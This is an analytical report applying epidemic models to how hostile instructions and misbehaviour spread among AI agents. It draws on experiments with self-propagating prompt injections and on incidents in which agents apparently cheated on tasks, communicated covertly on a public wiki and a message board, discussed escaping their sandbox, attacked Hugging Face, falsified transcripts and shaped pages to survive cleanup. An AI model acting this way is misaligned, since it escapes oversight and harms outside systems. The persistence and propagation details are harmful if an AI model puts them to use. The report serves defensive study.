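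Halstead and Righetti use the historical cases mainly to estimate damage. They put the cost of WannaCry at about $1 billion and NotPetya at about $10 billion, and think worst-case versions could have caused about $100 billion in damage. Both worms used powerful attack tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. Halstead and Righetti conclude from these cases that developing such tools is the main obstacle to launching a similar worm.

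They then ran a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters, with 17 to 21 respondents per round. One scenario assumed no further progress in AI. In the other, AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such tools within three months, and anyone could download the models, which had no safeguards.

In the second scenario, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 was about three times as high. Median expected damage from all such worms was two to five times as high, at tens of billions of dollars a year. The separate risk model, which counts only the first major attack, gives an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

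These projections depend on AI reaching a stated level of ability. Halstead and Righetti describe them as order-of-magnitude guides based on fragmentary evidence. Respondents disagreed widely about how willing states would be to launch such attacks and how capable mid-level attackers are. The two main historical cases are also less independent than they look, since both relied on the same leak and happened within weeks of each other.

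In the survey, the median expert expected AI to reach the stated level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Anthropic's Claude Mythos has since dramatically improved AI's ability to develop attack tools, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

### When the logistic curve worked

The logistic curve described most of Code Red's growth and the start of Slammer's because the worms' copies chose targets at random. Agents that exchange messages and files don't choose their contacts at random. Whom they reach depends on teams, permissions and shared folders, much as the spread of early viruses depended on who swapped disks. An agent that searched the internet for machines to copy itself to would be much closer to Code Red.

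Worms also copied themselves exactly, and a given machine was either vulnerable or not. In the OpenClaw trials, agents that passed on an instruction in their own words did not copy it exactly, and their vulnerability was not all-or-nothing. Instructions that spread as a fixed web page or add-on package come closer to the worm pattern.

The curve also holds only if nothing slows the spread except a shortage of new targets. Slammer met this condition for only a few minutes before limited bandwidth slowed it. Agents need computing power, and many depend on a vendor's servers, which limit each customer's requests. Such limits could slow an outbreak among agents too, but none of the four projections includes them.

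Random probing also made the worms easy to count. Moore and colleagues monitored a block of unused addresses that made up 1/256 of the internet, so they received about 1/256 of all random probes. A machine infected with Code Red probed that block about every 23 seconds on average. Agents that write to one another in private channels leave no such sample. Each operator sees only part of the traffic, and that part may not resemble the rest. Even the early growth rate, which Staniford could estimate from one site's records, would be hard to measure among such agents.

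## What controlled experiments with agents show

In an experiment, researchers can read every message and file, so they can count exposures that nobody would see in private channels. They can also test each assumption of a contagion model separately, such as whether the transmission probability p stays the same along a chain and whether some agents spread failure more than others.

### Assistants that share documents

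The most detailed evidence comes from *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a September 2026 study. It simulated 36 small groups of people, half in workplaces and half in private life. Each person had an assistant that read, wrote and edited documents on request, and a hostile instruction could spread only through those documents. Each run started with one infected document and lasted 10 to 20 time steps. The study ran every group twice with each of four AI models.

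The researchers counted an assistant as infected if its memory still contained the hostile goal, even if it had lost the instructions for passing the goal on. In the main experiment, an outside service run by the attacker restored the full instruction in each new document, so the copies did not degrade.

| Model | Assistants infected | Runs that reached a fourth hop | Chance that reading an infected document infects the reader |
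|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 100% |

The last column gives p for a single exposure, which is high for every model. But only 18% to 55% of the documents that clean assistants read were infected. This share depended on the model because infected assistants put the goal into only some of what they write, and some models included it more often than others. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro included it in about 85% of new documents, and the other two models about half as often. So the choice of model changed both p and the number of infectious contacts, which the equations treat as separate inputs.

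Most runs ended before the instruction had stopped spreading. A chain that reaches its fourth hop on the last step might have continued, so counting it as finished makes the instruction look less contagious than it is. To correct for this, the researchers used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They treated a chain as cut off if every agent was infected at the end, or if the run ended within three steps of the chain's deepest hop, since about 90% of hops took three steps or fewer.

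They also estimated the chance that a chain continues from one hop to the next. Let h be the total number of hops after the first in all runs, and d the number of chains that really stopped. The estimate is

h / (h + d)

If ten chains each reach the fourth hop, h is 30. Counting all ten as stopped gives an estimate of 75%. If nine were cut off and only one stopped on its own, the estimate rises to 97%.

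The corrected estimates were 71% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 84% for Kimi-K2.6, 93% for GPT-OSS-120B and 98% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The DeepSeek estimate is less certain than it looks, because the chain stopped in only four of the 69 runs and the other 65 were cut off. These percentages describe the longest chain in a run, which several infected assistants may have had a chance to extend, so they are not values of p.

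With GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6, the infected share ranged from zero to 100% among groups with similar workloads. Across the four models, measures such as group size and number of contacts hardly predicted the infected share. That finding is only weak evidence that networks don't matter, because in every group the first assistant could eventually reach all the others.

### Growth among 30 assistants

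The researchers also built three larger groups of 30 assistants, scheduled for 60 steps, with three infected documents at the start. They ran each group once per model. The instruction reached 60% to 80% of assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna, 77% to 97% with Kimi-K2.6, and 90% to 100% with the other two models.

These percentages are a poor guide to how far such an instruction would spread in a real company, because the researchers designed the larger groups so that outbreaks wouldn't die out or reach everyone too easily. For example, each assistant could receive the instruction through two to six independent documents.

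The number of infected assistants grew roughly linearly, by about one every two steps. The researchers attribute this to exposure, since assistants usually adopted the instruction once they read it but had to wait for an infected document to reach them. The schedule had about 190 tasks for 30 assistants, so each assistant acted about once every nine or ten steps. The median time between an assistant's infection and the infections it caused was ten steps for every model.

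Infected assistants usually caught the instruction during or soon after their first task, and the correlation between the time of first task and the time of infection was 0.96. The straight line therefore largely reflects when each assistant was scheduled to start its first task.

A population of 30 is also too small to show exponential growth clearly. In the logistic model, the number of new infections per step is proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the infected share. With three of 30 assistants infected, growth is already at 36% of its maximum rate, compared with 0.12% for three of 10,000. Infections could have grown roughly linearly even if the assistants mixed evenly, so the linear growth is only weak evidence against even mixing.

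Assistants infected in the first 15 steps infected an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others (R), depending on the language model. For those infected in steps 16 to 30, R was 0.4 to 0.9. The SIR model predicts such a fall. But the early estimates are based on only 19 to 30 assistants per language model. The highest, 2.1 for Kimi-K2.6, includes one assistant that infected 19 others, and would be about 1.4 without it.

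### How unequal the spreading was

In the 12 runs with 30 assistants, 318 assistants became infected. Of these, 53% infected no others, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of transmissions. Even if all assistants were equally infectious, chance would produce some inequality, so these percentages need to be compared with that baseline.

Of the 318 infected assistants, 286 did not start with an infected document, so each infected assistant infected at most 0.90 others on average (286/318). The table compares the observed shares with those expected with this mean under equal spreading and under a dispersion parameter, k, of 1.

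| | Infected no one | Transmissions caused by the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone (Poisson) | 41% | 53% |
| k = 1 | 53% | 67% |
| Observed | 53% | 69% |

A k of about 1 fits both figures well. The researchers fitted the full distribution and estimated 0.79. This implies less unequal spreading than the k of about 0.1 estimated for early COVID-19, but it still affects a forecast. With a k of 0.79 and the pooled early R of 1.66, an outbreak from one case would die out 64% of the time, compared with 33% under Poisson spreading.

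The pooled estimate combines models that differed widely. Kimi-K2.6 had a k of 0.37, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.62 and GPT-OSS-120B 1.18. GPT-5.6 Luna showed no inequality beyond chance, and none of its assistants infected more than three others. With only three runs per model, one unusual assistant can change these values a lot.

Timing explains part of the inequality, since an assistant infected near the end has little time to infect anyone. But among assistants infected by step 30, 43% still infected no one, and the top 20% caused 62% of transmissions.

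The three assistants that spread the instruction most infected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each wrote the most widely read documents in its run. But assistants with many readers were not noticeably more likely to become infected themselves. Among assistants with at least five tasks, 93% of those with many readers eventually became infected, compared with 92% of those with few.

### Documents that outlast their authors

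In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, an assistant wrote an infected document at step 5. That document infected 14 assistants directly over the next 41 steps. Including the infections those assistants passed on, it accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections.

The SIR model cannot describe this properly, because in it a case stops infecting others when its infectious period ends. A better model needs a separate term for documents. Suppose a compromised assistant writes w infected documents per round until it is cleaned, which happens with probability g per round. If each document stays in use for L rounds and gains r new readers per round, then

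R0 = w × r × L × p / g

For example, suppose w and g are both 0.5, r is 0.2 and p is 0.8. If documents stay in use for five rounds, R0 is 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. If they stay in use for 41 rounds, R0 is 6.6. In that case, resetting every assistant after one round would still leave R0 at 3.3, but deleting documents after five rounds would stop the spread. These values are only illustrative, and 41 steps was exceptional. The median time between when an infected document was written and when it caused an infection was three steps.

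Long-lived documents also make it hard to tell when an outbreak is over. In one run, infections stemming from one starting document stopped for 23 steps, then resumed and reached five more assistants. In another, the first assistant to read a starting document resisted it, but it infected three later readers. Those three and the assistants infected after them made up 25 of the run's 28 infections.

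The experiment did not measure cleanup, because nobody reset an infected assistant. In the smaller groups, memories retained the hostile goal almost perfectly for at least 15 steps. The researchers argue that resetting assistants would not end an outbreak while infected documents remain in use, but they did not test this.

### How agents respond to another agent's unsafe work

In September 2026, Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab studied a single step of spread. They examined whether an agent that rarely starts harmful work will continue harmful work that another agent has begun.

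The researchers built 20 scenarios, such as handling a refund or releasing software, and ran each scenario once under each of three conditions. In the first, the agent received a legitimate task. In the second, it received a direct request to do something harmful. In the third, it inherited another agent's unfinished harmful work and was told to continue. They counted harm only if the agent carried out the prohibited action.

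| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Inherited unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

All four models did more harm after inheriting unsafe work than after a direct request, though for Qwen3.8-27B the difference was only one scenario. A low rate of harm on ordinary tasks is therefore weak evidence about p. But each condition had only 20 runs, so the estimates are imprecise. Zero harm in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, and the true rate for GLM-5.3-Flash, measured at 40%, could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%.

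The amount of unsafe work that an agent inherited also mattered. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in 85% of runs when it inherited all of the work, but in none when it inherited about a quarter, half or three quarters. This doesn't necessarily mean that the agent resisted, because it never completed the task safely in the partial runs, but either ran out of time or left the task unresolved.

If every agent that did harm also passed the unsafe work on, R0 would exceed 1 above an average of 1.05 handoffs per agent for Qwen3.8-27B and 2.5 for GLM-5.3-Flash. The study did not test whether agents pass the work on. It also used unsafe work from a model modified to misbehave, so naturally occurring failures might influence agents less.

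To study contacts, the researchers audited 14 publicly documented set-ups for testing agents. One widely available default configuration let two supposedly separate environments exchange data over a shared network. The researchers sent three new markers from one environment to the other, and all three arrived. A similar attempt failed in another set-up, where each environment had its own network.

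The audit identified routes that spread could take but did not measure how often agents would use them. The researchers supplied the address themselves, and no AI model took part in the transfer. Wu and colleagues state that their results do not "demonstrate an autonomous cascade". They tested the route and the response separately and never observed a chain of agents infecting one another.

### Whether spread weakens along the chain

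In August 2026, Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether p stays constant from hop to hop. They planted an idea, either an ideology or an instruction to carry out some action, in chains of agents. The agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files.

For the action instructions, the infection rate fell slightly at the second hop and then stayed nearly constant. Ideologies could also keep spreading over ten hops, but their content often changed. In one chain, a message about American dominance turned into one about the importance of the computer systems the agents ran on. Whether p was constant therefore depends on what counts as an infection, because agents kept passing on some message but fewer of them held the original belief.

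The researchers ran a fixed number of meetings at each hop and divided them among the infected agents, so the design measures p rather than the growth of an outbreak. With 20 meetings per hop and a p of 0.5, the chance that none of the 20 spreads the infection is about one in a million, so the chain almost never dies out. If each infected agent met only one other agent per hop, the chance of a chain lasting 20 hops would also be about one in a million.

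Where an agent saved the instruction made a large difference to how often it spread. About 88% of newly infected agents saved it in a file that they loaded automatically at every start, and they infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. The others saved it elsewhere and infected the next agent in only 17% of meetings, mostly because they never tried to pass it on. The average p across both groups is about 0.50, but that value would be wrong for agents that cannot edit their startup file.

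The chance of adoption can also rise. In chains of 20 hops, agents sometimes altered the instruction, and some altered versions spread better than the original when the researchers tested each version in 50 new meetings. A model with a fixed p could therefore underestimate later growth.

In other experiments, the spread weakened. In *Thought Virus*, one biased agent passed its bias through a network of six agents, and the bias became weaker but did not disappear. *Share-Borne AI Virus* also reports a test without the outside service that restored the instruction. Assistants that had the instruction in memory left it out of 32% of the documents they wrote at the first hop, and about 65% at the second and third. Only 12% of runs reached a third hop. This test used a different model from the main experiment, so the missing service may not explain the whole difference.

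Spread also depended on the setting. In the teams of six coding agents, an ideology spread much less when it had to pass through one agent to reach the rest. On a simulated social network, Papadopoulos and colleagues could not get an ordinary post to spread beyond the first infected agent. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and those that adopted the idea wrote diluted versions of it. A forecast using a p measured in private conversations would have predicted far too much spread on the network.

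A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune. In many meetings, the warned agent also persuaded the infected one to remove the instruction from its files. Standard SIR and SIS models leave out this kind of recovery through contact, because they assume that members recover at a fixed rate regardless of whom they meet.

### Where logistic growth appeared

Early experiments produced the S-shaped curve that epidemic models predict. Lee and Tiwari (2024) simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents and found logistic growth in the number infected. Gu and colleagues had found the same pattern among image-sharing agents. Both simulations paired agents at random, so neither result reflects how real agents meet.

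The result in the towns also depended on how well agents retained the instruction. When it had no priority in their memories, infections fell to zero.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released a worm driven by an AI model on an isolated network of 33 machines, to which they had added common security flaws. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. The longest line of copies in each run averaged 5.1 generations, with a maximum of seven.

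A constant growth factor of about 1.5 per generation would produce roughly that many copies in five generations. If the worm kept spreading all week, each generation took about 33 hours, while Palisade's simulator produces a new round of copies about every 45 minutes. The worm had to find its targets and their flaws itself, whereas the agents in Palisade's tests started with a known target. Guan and colleagues report that 73.8% of the network was exploited, which is slightly too high. Their figure matches 23.1 exploited machines divided by 31.3 identified flaws, and dividing by all 33 machines gives 70%.

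| Experiment | Population | How agents met or chose targets | Observed spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Up to a million agents | Random pairs | Logistic |
| Lee and Tiwari | 10 to 50 agents | Random pairs | Logistic |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | 30 assistants | Scheduled document sharing | Roughly linear |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Chains of up to 20 hops | Fixed number of new pairs per hop | Nearly constant infection rate for actions |
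| Guan and colleagues | 33 machines | Worm searched a network for targets | 20.4 copies in seven days, on average |

### What small, uniform populations leave out

Small populations leave little room for exponential growth, and they also limit how many others one agent can infect. In a group of 30, one assistant can infect at most 29 others. The estimate of k from those groups therefore cannot show what would happen if one assistant's documents reached thousands of readers.

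In the document-sharing experiments, every assistant in a group ran on the same model. The researchers searched for a version of the instruction that worked on that model, which took between 109 and 4,002 trial runs. The measured p therefore applies to an instruction chosen because it spread well, in a population where every member was vulnerable to it.

Real populations may contain several AI models. In the larger groups, DeepSeek-V4-Pro assistants that were infected early went on to infect 1.6 others on average. If half the readers had run on a model immune to the instruction, and nothing else had changed, that number would have been about 0.8, too low for the outbreak to grow.

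## What incidents in deployed systems show

In an experiment, researchers know which agents read a hostile instruction and when. After a real incident, they have to work this out from surviving records, which usually show which agents acted but not which ones were exposed and did nothing. That makes it hard to estimate the transmission probability p, or even to tell whether anything spread from agent to agent.

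### Thousands of posts on a German wiki

In May and June 2026, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's posted thousands of messages on DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports that the researchers who found the messages think the agents had a web-lookup task that let them read the internet but not write to it. The agents used the wiki mainly to help one another with the task.

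*OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports more than 15,000 edits, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-given names. None of these totals gives the number of agents, which a model of spread needs. One agent can use several names, and two agents can choose the same one. Estimating p would also require the number of agents that read the wiki without posting, which an edit history does not record.

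*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that about 13,000 of the edits came within a single week. The burst could have come from agents rapidly drawing one another in, or equally from OpenAI starting a large batch of agents that week.

The agents also adapted to cleanup. Willison reports that they made backup pages with names chosen to outlast an alphabetical cleanup of the wiki. These names kept the pages in use for longer, which raises R0. A cleanup rate measured on the first pages deleted would therefore have been too high for the remaining pages.

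Outsiders found the posts only in late August. Fortune (2026) soon reported 12 more sites, with activity both before and after the period the first report covered. Volunteers then traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds consisted of a handful of posts, and many lacked independent confirmation. A chart of affected sites by date of discovery would mostly show when people started looking.

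### How agents found the Hugging Face message board

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI says the test was an internal evaluation and that its production safeguards would have detected the attack. The incident is therefore better evidence about how agents influence one another than about how far such behaviour would get in a commercial product.

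The most detailed account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

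The agents communicated through a software repository they all used, the kind of shared route Wu and colleagues looked for in their audit. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they found the board while searching the repository for ways to cheat. One agent posted the first message at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July. Within three hours 53 agents had posted, and within six hours 76 had.

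These totals fit two different explanations. In a simple contagion model, the rate of new cases is proportional to s × i. On a board that anyone can read, one message may be enough to infect every later visitor, in which case the rate is proportional to s alone. The table shows one version of each explanation, with the rates and population sizes chosen to match the two totals.

| Hours after the first message | Contagion | Independent discovery |
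|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 23 |
| 2 | 22 | 40 |
| 3 | 53 | 53 |
| 6 | 76 | 76 |

In the contagion version, each agent on the board initially brings in about 1.7 others per hour, and at most 76 agents can join. In the discovery version, 93 other agents each have a 24% chance per hour of finding the board, however many are already there. The totals at three and six hours can't distinguish the two versions, but a count after the first hour could.

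Discovery is closer to how the agents reached the board, since they found it by browsing rather than through messages sent to them. More messages may still have made the board easier to notice. The population was also not closed, because OpenAI started further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. Many of them joined, so the later growth partly reflects when OpenAI started new agents.

### How they joined the attack

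On the morning of 10 July, an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials it had found online. Some agents began using them, but participation stayed at about 20% of the agents on the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and another agent confirmed it and posted the result. Participation then climbed to more than 90%, and 100 agents joined in the peak hour.

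A logistic curve would probably fit that climb well but misrepresent its cause. A single post reached hundreds of readers, much as one would in the trading forum that every agent reads, and it changed what they thought an attack could achieve. In the equations, p jumped while contacts stayed the same. A forecast made on 10 July from the 20% already taking part would have been accurate only if it had anticipated the discovery.

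METR also had an AI model classify why those 100 agents joined. The model classified 97 as wanting to access or learn about the program that would score their work, 25 as having an assignment from another agent or dividing up work, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not check the classifications in detail. The classifications suggest that most agents already had a reason to attack and learned of an opportunity from the board.

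The participation rate also depends on which agents are counted. The 700 attackers are 58% of all the agents that used the board, but that total includes agents whose runs ended before the attack began. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the time, more than 90% took part.

The decline is just as easy to misread. Hugging Face's log, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, contains these numbers of hostile actions:

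| Date in July 2026 | Actions |
|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 |
| 10 | 1,135 |
| 11 | 7,677 |
| 12 | 3,892 |
| 13 | 1,130 |

An analyst who saw only the first two days would have concluded that the activity was dying out. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven main coordinators that METR identified. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. An SIR model fitted to the last three days would instead attribute the fall in activity to recovery or a shortage of new recruits.

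### What happened when OpenAI erased the messages

Agents were leaving each other messages before the July board. According to Willison's timeline, an agent left a note in the repository in May asking others for a file, and more agents found the note while browsing and began to reply. On 11 June, OpenAI started training a new experimental model that could read the messages earlier models had left.

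After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI replaced the repository with a fresh copy, which erased all the messages. New test runs began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. By 17:00 the next day, agents were exchanging messages again on a new board. Six hours later, another agent, unaware of that board, started the one that became popular.

If the behaviour had spread only through messages, erasing them should have ended it. It returned within a day, which suggests a cause that the agents had in common. They shared a repository, and many had impossible tasks. Training may also have contributed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that a training run had inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. A model trained while such boards existed could have learned the behaviour, and deleting messages would not remove it from the model's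 weights.

Agents in both incidents gave their messages or pages names that came late in the alphabet, and on the July board these names began with "zz". The source of this prefix is still disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that it came from the wiki. METR, which published its report before the wiki became public, offers a local explanation. The agents' usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix put messages at the top, and the board's founder may have copied it from an entry it had just seen. Agents in both incidents had a practical reason to choose late letters, so the shared habit is weak evidence that anything passed from one incident to the other.

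Agents from different companies can also misbehave in the same test. OpenAI reports that agents went beyond the permitted scope 19 times in a UK government evaluation that began on 25 July. Two cases involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved models from another lab. The shared task and environment may be enough to explain why models from both labs did this.

### Copying and reinvention on the same board

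Because the transcripts include the agents' reasoning, they sometimes show whether an agent copied an idea or came up with it independently. On 9 July, one agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, and nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent invented mailboxes again, apparently without having seen the first. Hours after that, a third agent inspected a mailbox, noted that this was a new convention and decided to adopt it. A chart would show three adoptions, but only the third is known to be a case of copying.

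Similarly, at least three agents seem to have falsified parts of their own transcripts before the agent whose method spread. METR suggests that the earlier agents' methods may not have spread because those agents did not post easy-to-use code, but it also says its reconstructed times could be wrong. In a test, these times were usually accurate to within a minute, but one was off by about nine hours.

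At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified actions, while more than 90% of active agents joined the Hugging Face attack on the same board. Using a single adoption probability, p, for everything posted on the board would therefore clearly be wrong, although the 7% figure is not an estimate of p because not every agent saw the falsification method.

The most precisely timed series tracks the spread of a harmless practice. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who wrote them. Nineteen agents adopted the practice by the end of the day, and METR lists when each first posted its key.

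| Time on 13 July (UTC) | New adopters | Total adopters |
|---|---|---|
| 07:30 to 08:00 | 5 | 5 |
| 08:00 to 08:30 | 3 | 8 |
| 08:30 to 09:00 | 6 | 14 |
| 09:00 to 09:30 | 3 | 17 |
| 09:30 to 10:00 | 2 | 19 |

The number of new adopters stayed roughly level, as it would if agents adopted the practice when they happened to read about it. If each adopter had recruited others at a fixed rate, that number should have risen with the total number of adopters, at least at first. But the series is short, and many agents had stopped running by then, so the practice may have run out of potential adopters.

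### Exposure without measured spread

Moltbook is a social network where OpenClaw agents post and comment. In early 2026, researchers counted 506 posts there containing hostile instructions over 72 hours. These posts are possible sources of contagion, but there seems to be no comparable count of the agents that read them, obeyed them or passed them on. If each post had 20 readers, there would have been 10,120 exposures. About 1,000 agents would then have been compromised if the chance of compromise per exposure (p) were 10%, and about ten if it were 0.1%.

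OpenAI published a note in September 2026 about self-replicating instructions that had appeared during training. The observation is a reason to take this kind of spread seriously, but estimating its rate would also require knowing how many agents read the instructions and how many of those reproduced them.

In February 2026, an attacker published a compromised version of the installation package for Cline, an AI coding assistant, and it reached about 4,000 machines in roughly eight hours. Each machine got the package from the same official source and none passed it on, so R was zero. The number of affected machines depended on how many people installed or updated Cline in those hours.

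The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was a far larger common-cause failure. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, and withdrew it after 78 minutes. No machine infected another, but someone who mistook the outage for a worm would calculate a doubling time of 3.4 minutes, shorter than Code Red's, because growth from one machine to 8.5 million takes about 23 doublings.

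The mistake would also lead to the wrong response. Disconnecting crashed machines from their neighbours would not have protected the others. Withdrawing the update stopped new crashes, but it would do nothing against a real worm.

### Why one curve fits several explanations

The economist Charles Manski described the underlying difficulty in 1993 as the reflection problem. Members of a group may behave alike because they influence one another or because they share circumstances, and data on group behaviour often can't show which. Let m be the share of agents in a group that cheat and x the share with impossible tasks. Suppose that

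m = a + b m + d x

where a is a constant, b is the influence of other agents' cheating, and d is the direct effect of impossible tasks. Solving for m gives

m = (a + d x) / (1 − b)

Comparing many groups lets us estimate the slope of m against x, which equals d/(1 − b), but not b and d separately. A slope of 0.5 could mean that agents ignore one another completely (b = 0, d = 0.5) or that they influence one another strongly (b = 0.8, d = 0.1). Preventing all contact would change nothing in the first case but would reduce the effect of impossible tasks by 80% in the second.

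Even when we know who was in contact with whom, contagion is generally impossible to separate from homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to be connected, if an unrecorded trait affects both their connections and their behaviour. Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed this in 2011. On the Hugging Face board, some agents formed teams with others that had exactly the same task. These teammates would probably try the same shortcut even if they ignored each other's messages.

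Language models are also more alike than people are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, choosing randomly among the wrong answers would produce a match 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Answering test questions is much simpler than working as an agent, but the result makes it risky to assume that similar failures in different systems must have spread from one to another.

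### Records that would separate the explanations

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, of which 10 are breaking a rule. Over the next four hours, the total rises to 29, 83, 214 and then 450. A logistic curve fits these numbers exactly. But a faulty tool released in growing stages could produce the same numbers, and so could agents reaching the same dead end at different times.

At the start of the fourth hour, 786 agents still follow the rule, and 300 of them have read a message from an agent breaking it. The table shows where the 236 new cases would occur under each explanation.

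| Explanation | New cases among the 300 readers | New cases among the 486 others |
|---|---|---|
| The messages persuade agents | 236 | 0 |
| A faulty tool reaches readers and others equally | 90 | 146 |
| Agents with the same impossible task try the same shortcut | 192 | 44 |

In the last row, 295 of the 786 agents have an impossible task. Agents with that task look for help, so 240 of the 295 are readers. Each of the 295 has an 80% chance of breaking the rule that hour, whether or not it has read a message. Readers are therefore seven times as likely as other agents to break the rule (64% compared with 9%), even though reading has no effect. The difference disappears when the analyst compares only agents with the impossible task.

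Investigators need a log of what each agent read and when, along with its model version, tools, task and starting time. The wording of messages also helps, because an agent that repeats another's peculiar mistake has probably copied it. Hiding messages from a random half of the agents would show more convincingly than these records whether messages spread the failure, because chance would decide which agents were exposed.

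METR's data include much of this for the agents on the board, but OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had interacted with it. The tens of thousands of agents that never found the board are missing from the data. Their transcripts could have shown how often an agent with an impossible task attacks an outside system without encouragement from others.

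## What it would take to validate a model of spread among agents

To validate a model of spread, researchers have to use it to predict outbreaks they didn't use to build it, then compare the predictions with what happens. Nobody seems to have done this for AI agents. Much of the work is careful record-keeping, and the laboratory part would be cheap.

### Deciding what counts as a case

Researchers need to define what counts as a case before they look at any data. *Share-Borne AI Virus* counted every assistant that kept the hostile goal as a case, but it also reported how many kept enough of the instructions to pass the goal on. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of assistants met the looser definition and 71% met the stricter one, so a forecast of 85% would be too low for the first and too high for the second.

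Validating a model also requires checking the labels used to count cases. In that study, an AI model labelled each memory according to whether the assistant had written hostile content during the current interaction. Of the 54 memories it labelled clean, 14 contained the full hostile instruction, carried over from earlier interactions. Such labels can be used to count new cases, but they miss assistants that already carry the instruction.

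### Recording the exposures that fail

In the study's 12 runs with 30 assistants, 42 assistants never became infected. According to the logs, 25 of them never read a document known to be infected, while 17 read at least one without adopting the goal, including one that read six infected versions. A modeller with only the final count could not tell whether assistants escaped infection because they had too few contacts (a low c) or strong resistance (a low p). Even with the logs, some cases remain uncertain, because eight of the 25 had read documents that nobody checked.

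Researchers need to measure contacts, adoption, onward spread and cleanup separately. They could do so from the log of reads that investigators need after an incident, if it also recorded who wrote each document, which version the agent read and what the agent did next. Papadopoulos and colleagues give a rough rule that an idea tends to spread exponentially if agents interact with more than 1/p others, where p is the chance that an interaction passes the idea on. Researchers therefore cannot tell from p alone whether an outbreak will grow.

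Measuring c, p and g separately also lets researchers check the equations. Suppose c is 2, p is 0.5 and g is 0.5, which gives an R0 of 2. If researchers trace early cases and find that each causes an average of only 1.2 others, one of the assumptions must be wrong. For example, each agent may be interacting repeatedly with the same few others.

Tracing infections introduces its own errors. *Share-Borne AI Virus* attributed each infection to the last document the assistant had read that was either a starting document or came from an infected assistant. It could check 24 of these links, and the document was infected in 23.

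### How many cases are enough

R is an average over cases, so the number of cases needed depends on how unequally they spread the condition. With a dispersion parameter of k, the variance in new cases per case is R + R²/k. Estimating R to within a margin m at 95% confidence then takes about

n = (1.96/m)² × (R + R²/k)

traced cases, meaning cases whose onward infections someone has counted in full. The table shows the result for an R of 1.

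| Spreading | Variance | Traced cases for a margin of 0.1 | Margin with 30 traced cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (Poisson) | 1 | 384 | 0.36 |
| k = 1 | 2 | 768 | 0.51 |
| k = 0.16 | 7.25 | about 2,800 | 0.96 |

The runs with 30 assistants contained 103 early cases across four AI models, with a pooled R of 1.66 and a k of 0.79. This formula gives a margin of 0.44, so R could be from about 1.2 to 2.1. After ten generations, projections from the two ends of that range differ more than 200-fold.

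Each run supplied about nine early cases, so collecting 384 would take about 45 runs and collecting 2,800 would take about 330. Even 330 runs would be affordable. The study's 4,002 development runs with GPT-5.6 Luna cost about $199 in model calls, or about five cents each. The larger groups had roughly ten times as many tasks, so 330 runs at that size might cost a few hundred dollars, plus the cost of judging the results.

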